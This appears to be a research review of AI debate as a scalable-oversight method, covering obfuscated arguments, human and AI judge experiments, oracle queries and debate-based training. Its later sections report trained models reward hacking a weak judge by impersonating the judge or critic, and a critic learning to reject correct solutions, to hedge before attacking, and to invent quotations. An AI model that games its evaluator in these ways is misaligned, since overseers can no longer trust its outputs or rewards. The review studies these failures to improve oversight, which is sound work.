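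One condition is stability, which roughly means that small errors in Bob's estimates must not change the conclusion. Suppose Alice is honest and her argument works only if all 1,000 of its claims are true. They are, but a dishonest Bob gives each one a 99.9% chance of being true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob has made a sound argument look doubtful, but each of his estimates is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice would struggle to win by disputing any one of them.

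An argument with plenty of spare evidence doesn't have this weakness. If Alice's conclusion needs only 600 of the 1,000 claims to be true, lowering the probability of each claim to 99.9% makes almost no difference. So prover-estimator debate suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. It is less suited to long proofs, where one mistake can invalidate the whole proof, unless somebody can restate the proof in a more robust form. Alice must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly, which rules out arguments that are true but beyond her understanding.

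Li and colleagues say the result avoids obfuscated arguments for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the accompanying paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading. Her caution seems right, because nobody has shown that the hard questions supervisors care about usually have stable arguments. A supervisor who can't follow an argument may also be unable to tell whether it is stable.

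### What Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about

More than a year after he and Brown-Cohen published this protocol, Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He added that the problem could affect any form of scalable oversight once people can no longer supervise the models reliably. In his view, researchers can't yet prove that any of the methods now in use would work, even for a simplified model of a superintelligent system.

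In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning such systems to be beyond the ability of today's institutions or any similar ones. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Given what he said in the interview, Irving can't be disagreeing because he believes debate already works. He hopes theory and small experiments can show which training methods fail and which still work despite a given obstacle, before anyone builds a system too capable to supervise. He expects AI to speed up the theory in particular, because a computer can check a proof. His new research organisation, Resolution, is pursuing several approaches because he doesn't know which will succeed.

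Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as mathematics, and some of what Irving says supports it. Irving thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies racing each other would find it hard to adopt them. A better debate protocol would not change that by itself. Irving told the interviewer that he wants governments to help slow development down, and that this should happen now.

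The existing theorems don't settle the disagreement. Irving can cite them as examples of guarantees that researchers proved after earlier protocols had failed, each under a weaker assumption about the honest debater. But stability and checkable procedures are still strong assumptions, and the theorems don't establish how often real problems meet them.

Experiments have not answered that question either. Irving has said that most scalable oversight experiments since the original work were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points, but Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, which makes this weakness harder to fix. A debate that short may leave little room to hide a flaw, so if a dishonest debater fails to hide one, that is weak evidence about longer debates between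 stronger models.

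## Experiments in which the judge may ask questions

In cross-examination, the opposing debater picks the step to check, so it doesn't matter if the judge is bad at choosing questions. Most experiments leave the choice to the judge. Two of them compared judges who could ask questions with judges who couldn't. In one, people who questioned the debaters were right no more often than people who only read the debate. In the other, AI judges were wrong more often with a fact oracle to question than without one.

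### Reading a debate or questioning the debaters

Khan and colleagues started the main test of the first comparison in December 2023, using the hidden science-fiction stories. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts and submitted the one a second model rated most persuasive.

In static debate, the judge read a finished debate of three rounds and picked an answer. In interactive debate, the judge could write a message after each of the first two rounds, and both debaters saw it before writing their next arguments. Both formats limited each argument to 150 words, so judges who asked questions didn't get more text from the debaters. The fixed number of rounds also kept judges from stopping too early, as some had in Michael and colleagues' study.

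The researchers hired 30 people at $35 an hour and kept 21 after a trial period. They chose judges who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well. They ignored accuracy because a real supervisor would have no answer key to select judges with. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, across static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy.

Judges were right in 88% of debates whether they could ask questions (the interactive version) or not (the static version). In a separate test, people who saw only each question and its possible answers got 60% right. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, though the evidence was much stronger for the static version (*p* = 0.001) than for the interactive one (*p* = 0.048). Across both versions, judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In static consultancy, GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions and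 a person read the transcript.

Judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, including the trial runs, an average of at least nine minutes each. Khan and colleagues don't give separate times for the two kinds of debate. But the system took 30 to 60 seconds to produce each new round, so a judge in an interactive debate spent one to two minutes waiting and also needed time to think of questions. Reading a finished debate therefore probably took less time for the same accuracy.

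The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each version of debate received about 240 verdicts. At 88% accuracy, the difference between two samples of that size has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. The actual margin is somewhat larger because the same judges and questions appear repeatedly.

Every AI judge that Khan and colleagues tested was less accurate when the debate included questions to the debaters. The debates covered 400 questions about stories. GPT-4 Turbo questioned the debaters, and several models judged the same transcripts. The weaker judges only read GPT-4 Turbo's questions, so the test doesn't show how they would do if they could ask about their own doubts.

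Questions can also reveal what the judge is thinking. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the debates from the human trial, its confidence was closer to its accuracy in the interactive debates. Khan and colleagues think this is because the model could read the human judge's messages. The debaters could read them too, and a dishonest debater could use them to learn which doubts to target.

### Why the questions may not have helped

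Khan and colleagues were surprised by the result, since questions let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Their analysis of the mistakes suggests the reason is that a judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence but can't say which passage is missing. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the matter. It had failed to address a question from the judge in only 5%.

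These percentages combine static and interactive debates and cover fewer than 60 wrong verdicts, but they fit what the judges reported. In a survey during the trial runs, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. If so, a question would help mainly by leading to a new quote.

Another possible reason is that the opponent already does much of the questioning. AI judges assessing consultancies became more accurate with extra rounds of questions, and the dishonest consultant became less persuasive. Extra rounds did not bring these gains in debates, and the weaker judges got worse after the second round.

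The judges could have learned more from the debates. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. Each judge saw a separately generated debate, so some of that gain may come from having more than one set of quotes.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges can misunderstand how they are scored. During training, judges saw a score based on the quadratic rule, which rewards honest credences, but many concluded that they should always report maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score, told the judges to aim for well-calibrated answers, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration exercise. If people misunderstand a proper scoring rule on its own, adding query charges and overspending fines will probably confuse them more.

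### Later studies with questions

In their 2024 study of weak AI judges, Kenton and colleagues left out interactive debate, in which the judge can ask questions, because Khan and colleagues had found that it brought no improvement. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. Questions might work differently in some of their tasks, which had no hidden text, since a judge who can see a whole calculation can ask about a particular line.

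Michael and colleagues had been more optimistic about letting the judge ask questions. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about the same kind of story. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, a judge who couldn't read the story at all, and the judge's chance to ask questions. All three changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much the judge's questions contributed.

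More recent studies with human judges also don't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 and could question the AI debaters over three rounds. They were right in 70.1% of 448 debates, up from 63.2% before the debate. No group read the debates without asking questions, so the gain could come entirely from the arguments.

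The same study gives some reason to doubt that questions protect people from a persuasive adviser. In 140 consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Although the judges could question the consultant, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. The study can't show whether they would have done even worse without questions.

Carro and colleagues allowed questions in consultancy but not in debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate and didn't improve after a consultancy, so people can benefit from a debate without asking questions. But only the debates had an opponent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of questions. No later study with human judges appears to have repeated the direct comparison between static and interactive debate.

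### A few questions to a fact oracle

Marcellino's experiment with invented continents comes closer to isolating the effect of a query, although the judge questioned a fact oracle instead of the debaters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three continents and 106 questions about them. Answering each question required several facts from the page. Each question had a right answer, a plausible wrong answer and a suggested argument for the wrong one.

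Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. A random draw decided which copy spoke first. The judges were another copy of the same model and the smaller Llama 3 8B. Each judge assessed the same transcripts at every budget up to five queries, so differences in debate difficulty can't explain differences between those budgets.

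The oracle was another copy of the 70B model, instructed to answer "no" only if the page contradicted a claim. There was no penalty for queries. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The number of debates was calculated from the percentages.

| Query budget | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (6 of 318) | 18.6% (59 of 318) |
| 1 | 8.8% (28 of 318) | 21.4% (68 of 318) |
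| 2 | 9.4% (30 of 318) | 26.1% (83 of 318) |
| 5 | 5.3% (17 of 318) | 23.0% (73 of 318) |
| 20 | 0.0% (0 of 39) | not run |

Both judges did worst with two questions. The 70B judge did somewhat better with five and made no mistakes in the small test with 20. The 8B judge couldn't be included in that test because asking many questions filled its context window.

A judge who weighed every reply correctly wouldn't do worse on average with queries that carried no penalty, because it could ignore the replies. The increase in wrong verdicts therefore means the judges misinterpreted the replies. Marcellino read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

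### When the oracle rejects a nearly true claim

The more common cause for the 70B judge, in about 60% of these cases, was that it asked about a true or nearly true claim from the honest debater and the oracle said it was false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". According to the page, the Directorate had paid, but there was no mention of whether it had disputed the penalty, and the oracle answered "no".

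The oracle should have answered "not addressed" under its own instructions. But the question was also badly chosen, because it combined an important claim with a detail that probably didn't matter. The judge could have avoided the problem by asking only about the payment. A tight budget encourages judges to combine claims like this, because asking about each one separately would use two queries.

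How much a "no" from the oracle should lower the judge's confidence depends on how often the oracle rejects honest claims. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the honest debater's answer and believes that the oracle rejects 5% of honest claims and 40% of dishonest ones. A "no" to the honest debater lowers the judge's confidence to 33%. If the oracle actually rejects 30% of honest claims because debaters tend to embellish them, the judge's confidence should fall only to 75%.

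### When a true answer misleads

The 8B judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took the confirmation as a reason to prefer that debater. In the debate about the Keth Blockade, for instance, a judge might ask whether the Confederacy had kept control of the mountain passes. A "yes" would make the dishonest debater seem reliable without showing that the blockade had weakened the Compact.

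The judge's error here is to ignore how the debater selected the claim. Suppose a judge is 60% confident in answer A and 40% in answer B. The debater for B makes a claim, and the judge checks it with an oracle that is never wrong. The judge treats the claim as if somebody had drawn it at random from all the claims that might support B, and assumes that such a claim would be true 80% of the time if B is right and 40% of the time if A is right. After a "yes", the judge's credence in B is

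(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 57%,

so the judge switches to B.

But the debater has read the page and can look for something true that sounds good for B. Suppose it finds such a claim 95% of the time if B is right and 90% of the time if A is right. The correct calculation is then

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 41%.

The "yes" has told the judge almost nothing, and the verdict should still be A.

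With no queries, this judge would be right 60% of the time. With one query, the judge chooses B after every "yes" and A after every "no". The judge is then right in 95% of the cases where B is right but only 10% of the cases where A is right, or 44% overall. The query reduces accuracy by 16 percentage points even though every reply is true.

A "no" would have been more useful. It should lower the judge's credence in B from 40% to 25%, because a debater with the right answer is less likely to need a false claim. But the judge would get a "no" only 8% of the time. The judge would do better to ask about a claim that would probably be false if B were wrong, which in the Keth debate could be one about the Compact's total output after the blockade. The opponent has also read the page, so it is often in the best position to point out such a claim.

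### Other ways to misread evidence

AI judges can also give a check too little weight. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing the labels that told the judge whether a quote came from the story. With their first instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same even when they marked one side's genuine quotes as unverified. After they explained the labels more forcefully, accuracy rose when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked as unverified and fell when the honest debater's were. So a judge who relies on checks is also easier to mislead with a faulty one, as happened when Marcellino's oracle rejected honest claims.

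People also misjudge evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The facts of the story stayed the same, but verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

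This result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction. The participants couldn't ask questions. Questions might have exposed some of the fallacies, but they would also have given the debaters another chance to use the same tricks.

### How strong the oracle result is

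Marcellino's 318 debates cover only 106 questions, and three debates on the same question are likely to turn out alike. In the worst case, all three always have the same result, leaving only 106 independent cases. In that case, by a rough calculation that treats the budgets as separate samples, the 70B judge's rise from 1.9% to 9.4% would be about 2.4 times its standard error, which is more than chance usually produces. The 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 26.1% would be only about 1.3 times its standard error. Both budgets used the same transcripts, so a paired analysis might give stronger evidence.

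The result at 20 queries, no mistakes in 39 debates, is much weaker evidence. A judge with a true error rate of 1.9%, the rate without queries, would have a 47% chance of getting the same result. At an error rate of 5.3%, the chance would be about 12%. So the test doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none, and it is only weak evidence that they are better than five.

The 70B judge also had almost no room to improve. Without queries, it knew only what the debaters said about the continents and was still right 98% of the time, so queries could remove at most six mistakes but could add hundreds. The dishonest debaters may have been unconvincing. The 8B judge had more room to improve and still didn't, which makes the result harder to dismiss, but its decline is less certain than the 70B judge's.

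A better oracle would probably prevent many of the 70B judge's errors, which Marcellino attributes more to the experiment's design than to anything deep. The 8B judge's mistake seems more likely to occur elsewhere because it doesn't require the oracle to be wrong. But both judges date from 2024, and current models may be much better at noticing that a confirmed claim is irrelevant. Nobody had trained either judge to choose queries, or the debaters to exploit them. Training judges on the evidence debaters select might reduce these errors.

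The debaters also couldn't respond to the oracle's answers. The honest debater couldn't point out that a claim the oracle had confirmed was irrelevant, or that a claim it had rejected was nearly true, with only the words "without dispute" unsupported. The experiment therefore tested checks made after a debate had ended, which may be more dangerous than checks made during one.

### What a better test would vary

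Marcellino wanted to let the judge question the debaters as well but ran out of money for computing. A new experiment could compare four versions of the same debates: one without questions, one with questions to the debaters, one with questions to an oracle, and one where the debaters can reply to the oracle's answers. The debates should be hard enough that a judge who can't ask questions is right only 70% to 80% of the time.

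Experimenters could also vary who chooses the claim to check. If a judge does better when the opponent chooses, or even when the choice is random, the main problem is the judge's choice of questions. If accuracy falls whoever chooses, the judge is probably misreading the answers. Experimenters could also set the oracle's error rate, for instance at 0%, 5% and 20%, and tell only some judges what it is. In another condition, they could add answers to irrelevant questions to see whether the extra text alone confuses the judge.

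Charges for questions and penalties for wrong verdicts should be added after that, because a judge who misinterprets replies will also misjudge their value. The experiment would need far more debate questions than the earlier experiments. It would need about 900 independent debates in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%. Using the same debates in every condition could reduce that number, but three debates on one question still wouldn't count as three independent cases.

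## Training judges and debaters under a limit on evidence

The judges in Marcellino's experiment treated claims chosen by a debater as if they were a random sample. Practice might correct this, since a judge who saw thousands of debates and learned the true answer after each one could find out how little a confirmed claim means when a debater picked it. But the debaters would be practising too, and could learn which claims still fool the judge.

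The judge's verdict on each transcript determines the debaters' reward, so training leads them to do more of whatever wins. Developers can keep the judge frozen throughout or use on-policy judge training, which trains the judge to give the true answers based on the evidence that debaters currently choose to show it. Different evidence wins as the judge changes, so on-policy training continually requires fresh debates.

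On-policy training requires questions with known answers, and supervisors don't have those for the tasks where they most need help. Irving and colleagues froze their judge in 2018 for this reason, arguing that training it alongside the debaters "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". In 2023, Anthropic suggested that developers could train the judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze it and move to a new task. This works only if the skill of judging carries over.

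A fixed limit on what the judge sees makes the choice of evidence more important. If the judge sees only four pieces, an agent may be able to show a misleading passage and leave out all the correcting context that a judge who read everything would see. Images are convenient for studying this because an agent can't lie about a pixel and can only choose which pixels to show.

### The pixel experiment of 2018

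Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. The judge was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They then stopped training the judge and had two debaters, who saw the whole image, take turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search program played both sides and tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

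When the dishonest debater had to name its digit before the first pixel, the honest debater won 85.2% of debates with four pixels and 88.9% with six. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest debater, the honest debater won only 59.7% and 74.4% of the time, respectively. Naming the digit in advance helps the honest debater, who can then pick pixels that rule out one particular lie instead of nine.

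The test was demanding because the program played each image against all nine possible lies and counted a loss if any succeeded. Most successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could show only bright pixels, so they couldn't prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

But the experiment's only comparison was with randomly chosen pixels. A single agent choosing all the pixels might have done just as well, and there was no consultancy condition to test that.

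### Four cells out of 36

In August 2026, researchers published a successor that included consultancy. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. The images came from three collections with ten classes each: MNIST digits, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The researchers also made an adjusted version of each collection, for six versions in total. A simple linear classifier does no better than chance on the adjusted versions, so only more complex patterns reveal the class.

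In consultancy, the agent names a class and picks all four cells. In a two-turn debate, the agent names a class and picks two cells, and an opponent then picks the other two to lower the judge's confidence in that class. In a four-turn debate, the two sides take turns picking one cell at a time. The agents needed no training because a program found their best play against the judge by checking every possibility.

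The agent names whichever class will end up with the highest score from the judge, even if that class is wrong. The most important measure is therefore answer accuracy, which is how often the agent names the true class. It matters more than how often the judge is right because developers would normally use a trained agent's answers without staging a debate each time.

The judge can recognise 99.2% of MNIST digits from four cells if somebody picks them to support the class that a classifier sees in the full image, compared with 60.6% from four random cells. The next table shows results for a judge trained on random cells and then frozen. The "average" column is for an agent that selects no evidence and names the class the judge favours on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The last two columns give answer accuracy for agents playing as well as possible.

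| Dataset version | Judge, random cells | Average of all sets | Consultancy | Two-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, adjusted | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| FashionMNIST, adjusted | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

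The researchers also weakened the agents by making them choose at random from a list of their best options. The longer the list, the weaker the agent, and an agent choosing from every option gives the answer in the "average" column. As the consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six versions, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at full strength it was between 4.0 points below the average and 1.8 points above it.

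Suppose a digit is a 4, but about 59 of the possible four-cell sets (0.1%) give the judge more confidence in 9 than any other set gives it in 4. A random draw would almost never pick one of these sets. The strongest consultant always finds one and answers 9. An opponent who controls two of the four cells can usually keep the judge from seeing such a set.

So the opponent prevented harmful selection but did little to find better evidence. Debate between equally strong agents beat the average by at most 2.9 points at any strength tested. The average is a good answer here because random parts of an image usually hint at the true class. Random lines from a book rarely answer a specific question, so the average probably wouldn't be a good answer for the hidden stories that Khan and colleagues used.

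### When the judge could learn

The researchers then trained judges on-policy. At every step, the agents searched for the evidence that would work best against the current judge, and the researchers updated the judge to favour the true class given that evidence. A full search would have been too slow, so they limited each protocol to scoring 1,296 plays per image. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of four cells. In a two-turn debate, the first agent tried 36 pairs of cells, each against 36 replies. In a four-turn debate, each turn had six candidate cells, which also gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 plays.

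For each debate, the researchers trained a second judge that saw the same cells without knowing who had revealed them. The table gives judge accuracy on MNIST when the opponent only attacks.

| | Judge can't see the named class | Judge sees the named class |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79% | 94.42% |
| Two-turn debate | 92.30% | 93.34% |
| Two-turn, sources shuffled | 86.98% | 94.07% |
| Four-turn debate | 85.19% | 88.91% |
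| Four-turn, sources shuffled | 73.67% | 87.90% |

When the judge couldn't see the named class, knowing who had revealed each cell added 5.3 points in two-turn debates and 11.5 in four-turn debates. These gains may be less impressive than they sound, because such a judge has to guess which class the first agent is supporting, and the agent's own cells are the best clue.

Once the judge could see the class, the sources made little difference, and the judge learned to believe the agent nearly always. The judge still learns to reject false claims that the cells expose, because believing them raises its error in training, and the agent then no longer gains by making them. Some false claims survive because four cells can't expose them.

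No form of debate clearly beat consultancy with these judges. In a separate run on CIFAR-10 with a smaller search, two-turn debate gave the right answer 46.0% of the time and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant. On the adjusted clothing images, one version of debate was right 76.2% of the time and consultancy 75.5%. With a frozen judge, consultancy was right only 50.6% of the time on the same images. Training the judge therefore seems to have prevented most of the errors that an opponent had been correcting. The two consultancy figures aren't fully comparable, because the consultant facing a trained judge could try only about 2% of the possible sets and so had less chance of finding one that fooled the judge.

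The tight limit also put debate at a disadvantage, because the opponent used half of the judge's evidence to undermine the claim, leaving two cells to support it. The researchers suggest testing a split of three cells to one. They also gave the agents a crude language of one extra bit per cell to see whether arguments would help. Accuracy changed by about a point at most, and the agents mainly used the bits to repeat the class they had already named. The judges were small image classifiers, and a more capable judge might benefit more from both the opponent and the arguments.

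### Three payoff rules for the opponent

The results above apply to an opponent that never has to defend an answer of its own. The researchers also tried two other rules for the opponent's payoff, and the choice of rule affects whether anyone has a reason to show the judge useful evidence.

A pure critic gains by lowering the judge's confidence in the first agent's class. If the first agent names 7, the critic does well by choosing cells that leave the judge 30% confident in 7 and less than 15% confident in every other digit, even though 7 is still the best guess. Criticism is easy under this rule, and it can make the judge less confident than the evidence warrants.

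Requiring the opponent to name a rival class at once is meant to make criticism riskier. The first agent's payoff is the judge's final probability for its own class minus that for the opponent's. Suppose the first agent names 7, and the judge will end up giving 7 a probability of 80% and the best rival 10%. The opponent loses 0.7 by naming that rival, so it does better by also naming 7, which makes the difference zero whatever the judge sees. The choice of cells to reveal then has no effect on either agent's payoff. On MNIST, the judge that couldn't see the named classes was right only 58.4% of the time under this rule, no better than with random cells, although the first agent named the right digit 93.8% of the time.

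Forbidding the opponent to repeat the answer would solve this for digits. But with open questions, it is hard to tell when two answers really differ. Irving and colleagues also allowed both debaters to give the same answer so that neither would be forced to lie.

If the opponent names its class last, after all the cells are visible, it picks whichever class is ahead. The first agent gets zero if that is its own class and loses otherwise. If it named 7, and 7 is at 45% and 1 at 50%, it loses 0.05. Every cell therefore matters to both agents. Judge accuracy was 87.8% under this rule, far above 58.4% but below the 92.3% for the pure critic. When judges could see the named classes, accuracy was between 93.3% and 94.1% under all three rules. The researchers recommend naming the rival class last in tests with language models, but for now the case for it rests more on the incentives than on measured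 gains.

Training the judge for the wrong task hurt results more than any payoff rule did. In an abandoned version, the judge learned only to say whether the agent's claim was true, instead of choosing among the ten classes. The judge's training error fell steadily, but for ten of the 13 judges, the agent's answers ended up right about 10% of the time, which is chance. This may be because a judge who gives every claim a 10% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated if the agent names classes at random, and such a judge gives the agent no reason to prefer the true class.

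Rewarding the opponent for winning also has a more theoretical problem. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that some sound arguments have no winning reply. In the worst case, every opponent loses every round, so a worst-case standard can't distinguish a good opponent from a lazy one. They construct an example with one repeated question in which a lazy opponent lets the first debater stay wrong forever with probability one quarter. If the opponent is scored only on rounds it could have won, the first debater makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But developers would have to know when a winning reply existed to use that score directly.

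### Training language models to judge

Early experiments with language models tested whether verdicts would become more accurate as debaters got better at winning. In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters and a judge together on questions about stories hidden from the judge, with no limit on how much the debaters could quote. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but it was not strongly linked to the debaters' skill. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported such a link. Its judge, trained on people's verdicts and then frozen, became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters trained, but its accuracy showed no such trend with consultants.

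The scam-video detector in *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to on-policy judge training. The researchers trained one model to argue both sides, as a prosecutor claiming that a video is a scam and as a defender claiming that it isn't. They wanted the judge to practise on the kind of arguments it would see in use. Because a debater might argue unusually well about videos it had trained on, they split the training videos in half and used a debater trained on one half to produce debates about the other. The judge learned from these debates, from debates written by a stronger model, and from some videos without any debate.

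The researchers measured how often a misleading argument, built from real details of the video, turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They compared this rate with that of the same model trained on the same videos but without debates.

| Judge model | Misleading side only: trained without debates | Misleading side only: trained with debates | Both sides: trained without debates | Both sides: trained with debates |
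|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 12.9% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The gain in ordinary accuracy was smaller, from 92.7% to 93.4% for the first model and from 92.9% to 94.4% for the second. For the first model, accuracy was still 93.3% when the judge ruled without a debate, so the debates helped mainly during training.

These judges had an easier task than the ones in the image experiment because they had no limit on evidence and could check every argument against the same frames and text that the debaters had. One stronger model wrote both the misleading arguments in the test and many of those in training, which probably made the test arguments look familiar. Wang and colleagues also did not reward the debaters for beating the trained judge, so the debaters had no incentive to search for its remaining weaknesses.

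### Debate as a reward for solving problems

In the Google DeepMind training runs with a fixed judge, Kenton and colleagues let the debaters search for weaknesses. The solver and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems on its own. In the baseline, the solver had no critic and was rewarded for convincing the judge. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

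The baseline solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, which is known as reward hacking. It wrote comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the true answers for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that solver. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's true peak was higher than the baseline's, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

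They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. But some of this stability might come from slower training. Debate used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

Rewards affected the critic's behavior more than instructions did. One prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against them. Critics trained with either prompt ended up equally adversarial. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

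In early runs without a word limit, the critic also won on almost every problem by writing much longer critiques as training went on, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. They work as a limit on evidence, since the critic has to choose what to tell the judge instead of overwhelming it with text. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy did not fall.

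The limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think this could matter, but they don't quantify the effect. Training and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits, perhaps because a critic can often explain a decisive mistake in a mathematics problem in a sentence or two. It would be harder to explain in 50 words why a research agent's choice of subgroups makes its main finding unreliable.

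A weaker judge needed more debate. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts deteriorated faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored the solver's accuracy to nearly the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. In the debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

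Another test suggests that part of the difficulty lies with the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict. Training the judge might help, but these runs didn't include that.

### A critic that learned to reject correct answers

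A smaller project in 2026 showed that a pure critic can behave very badly. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as solver and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The solver became more accurate, finishing between a solver trained with the judge alone and one trained on the true answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the methods no longer differed clearly. The plots come from a single random seed, so even the ordering with the weak judge is tentative.

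After about 50 training steps with the longer debates, the weak judge began rejecting correct solutions far more often. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Because it spoke last, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer answer. Possible fixes include simultaneous final statements and a large penalty for any critique the solver can show to be spurious.

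The solver kept improving because its training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions earn no reward, but they earn more on average than wrong ones, so training still favors them. The judge would be too unreliable to decide whether to accept any particular solution, however, because it rejects 90% of correct ones. Developers who want reliable verdicts as well as a better solver have to measure the judge's accuracy as well as the solver's improvement.

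### Whether the critic has to be trained

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the critic's contribution without training any models. It used best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger *n* simulates more training. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, and a judge scored the results. They could then strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

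The study used 28 difficult questions from three areas: programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs. In the main test, the debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a weaker open model that answered with a single word. On the programming questions, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy, and adding an unselected critique reversed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques rather than an unselected one made almost no difference in any of the three areas.

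Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Letting the solver think longer instead of holding a debate did worse than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no measurable effect from rebuttals when critics and judges were used without training.

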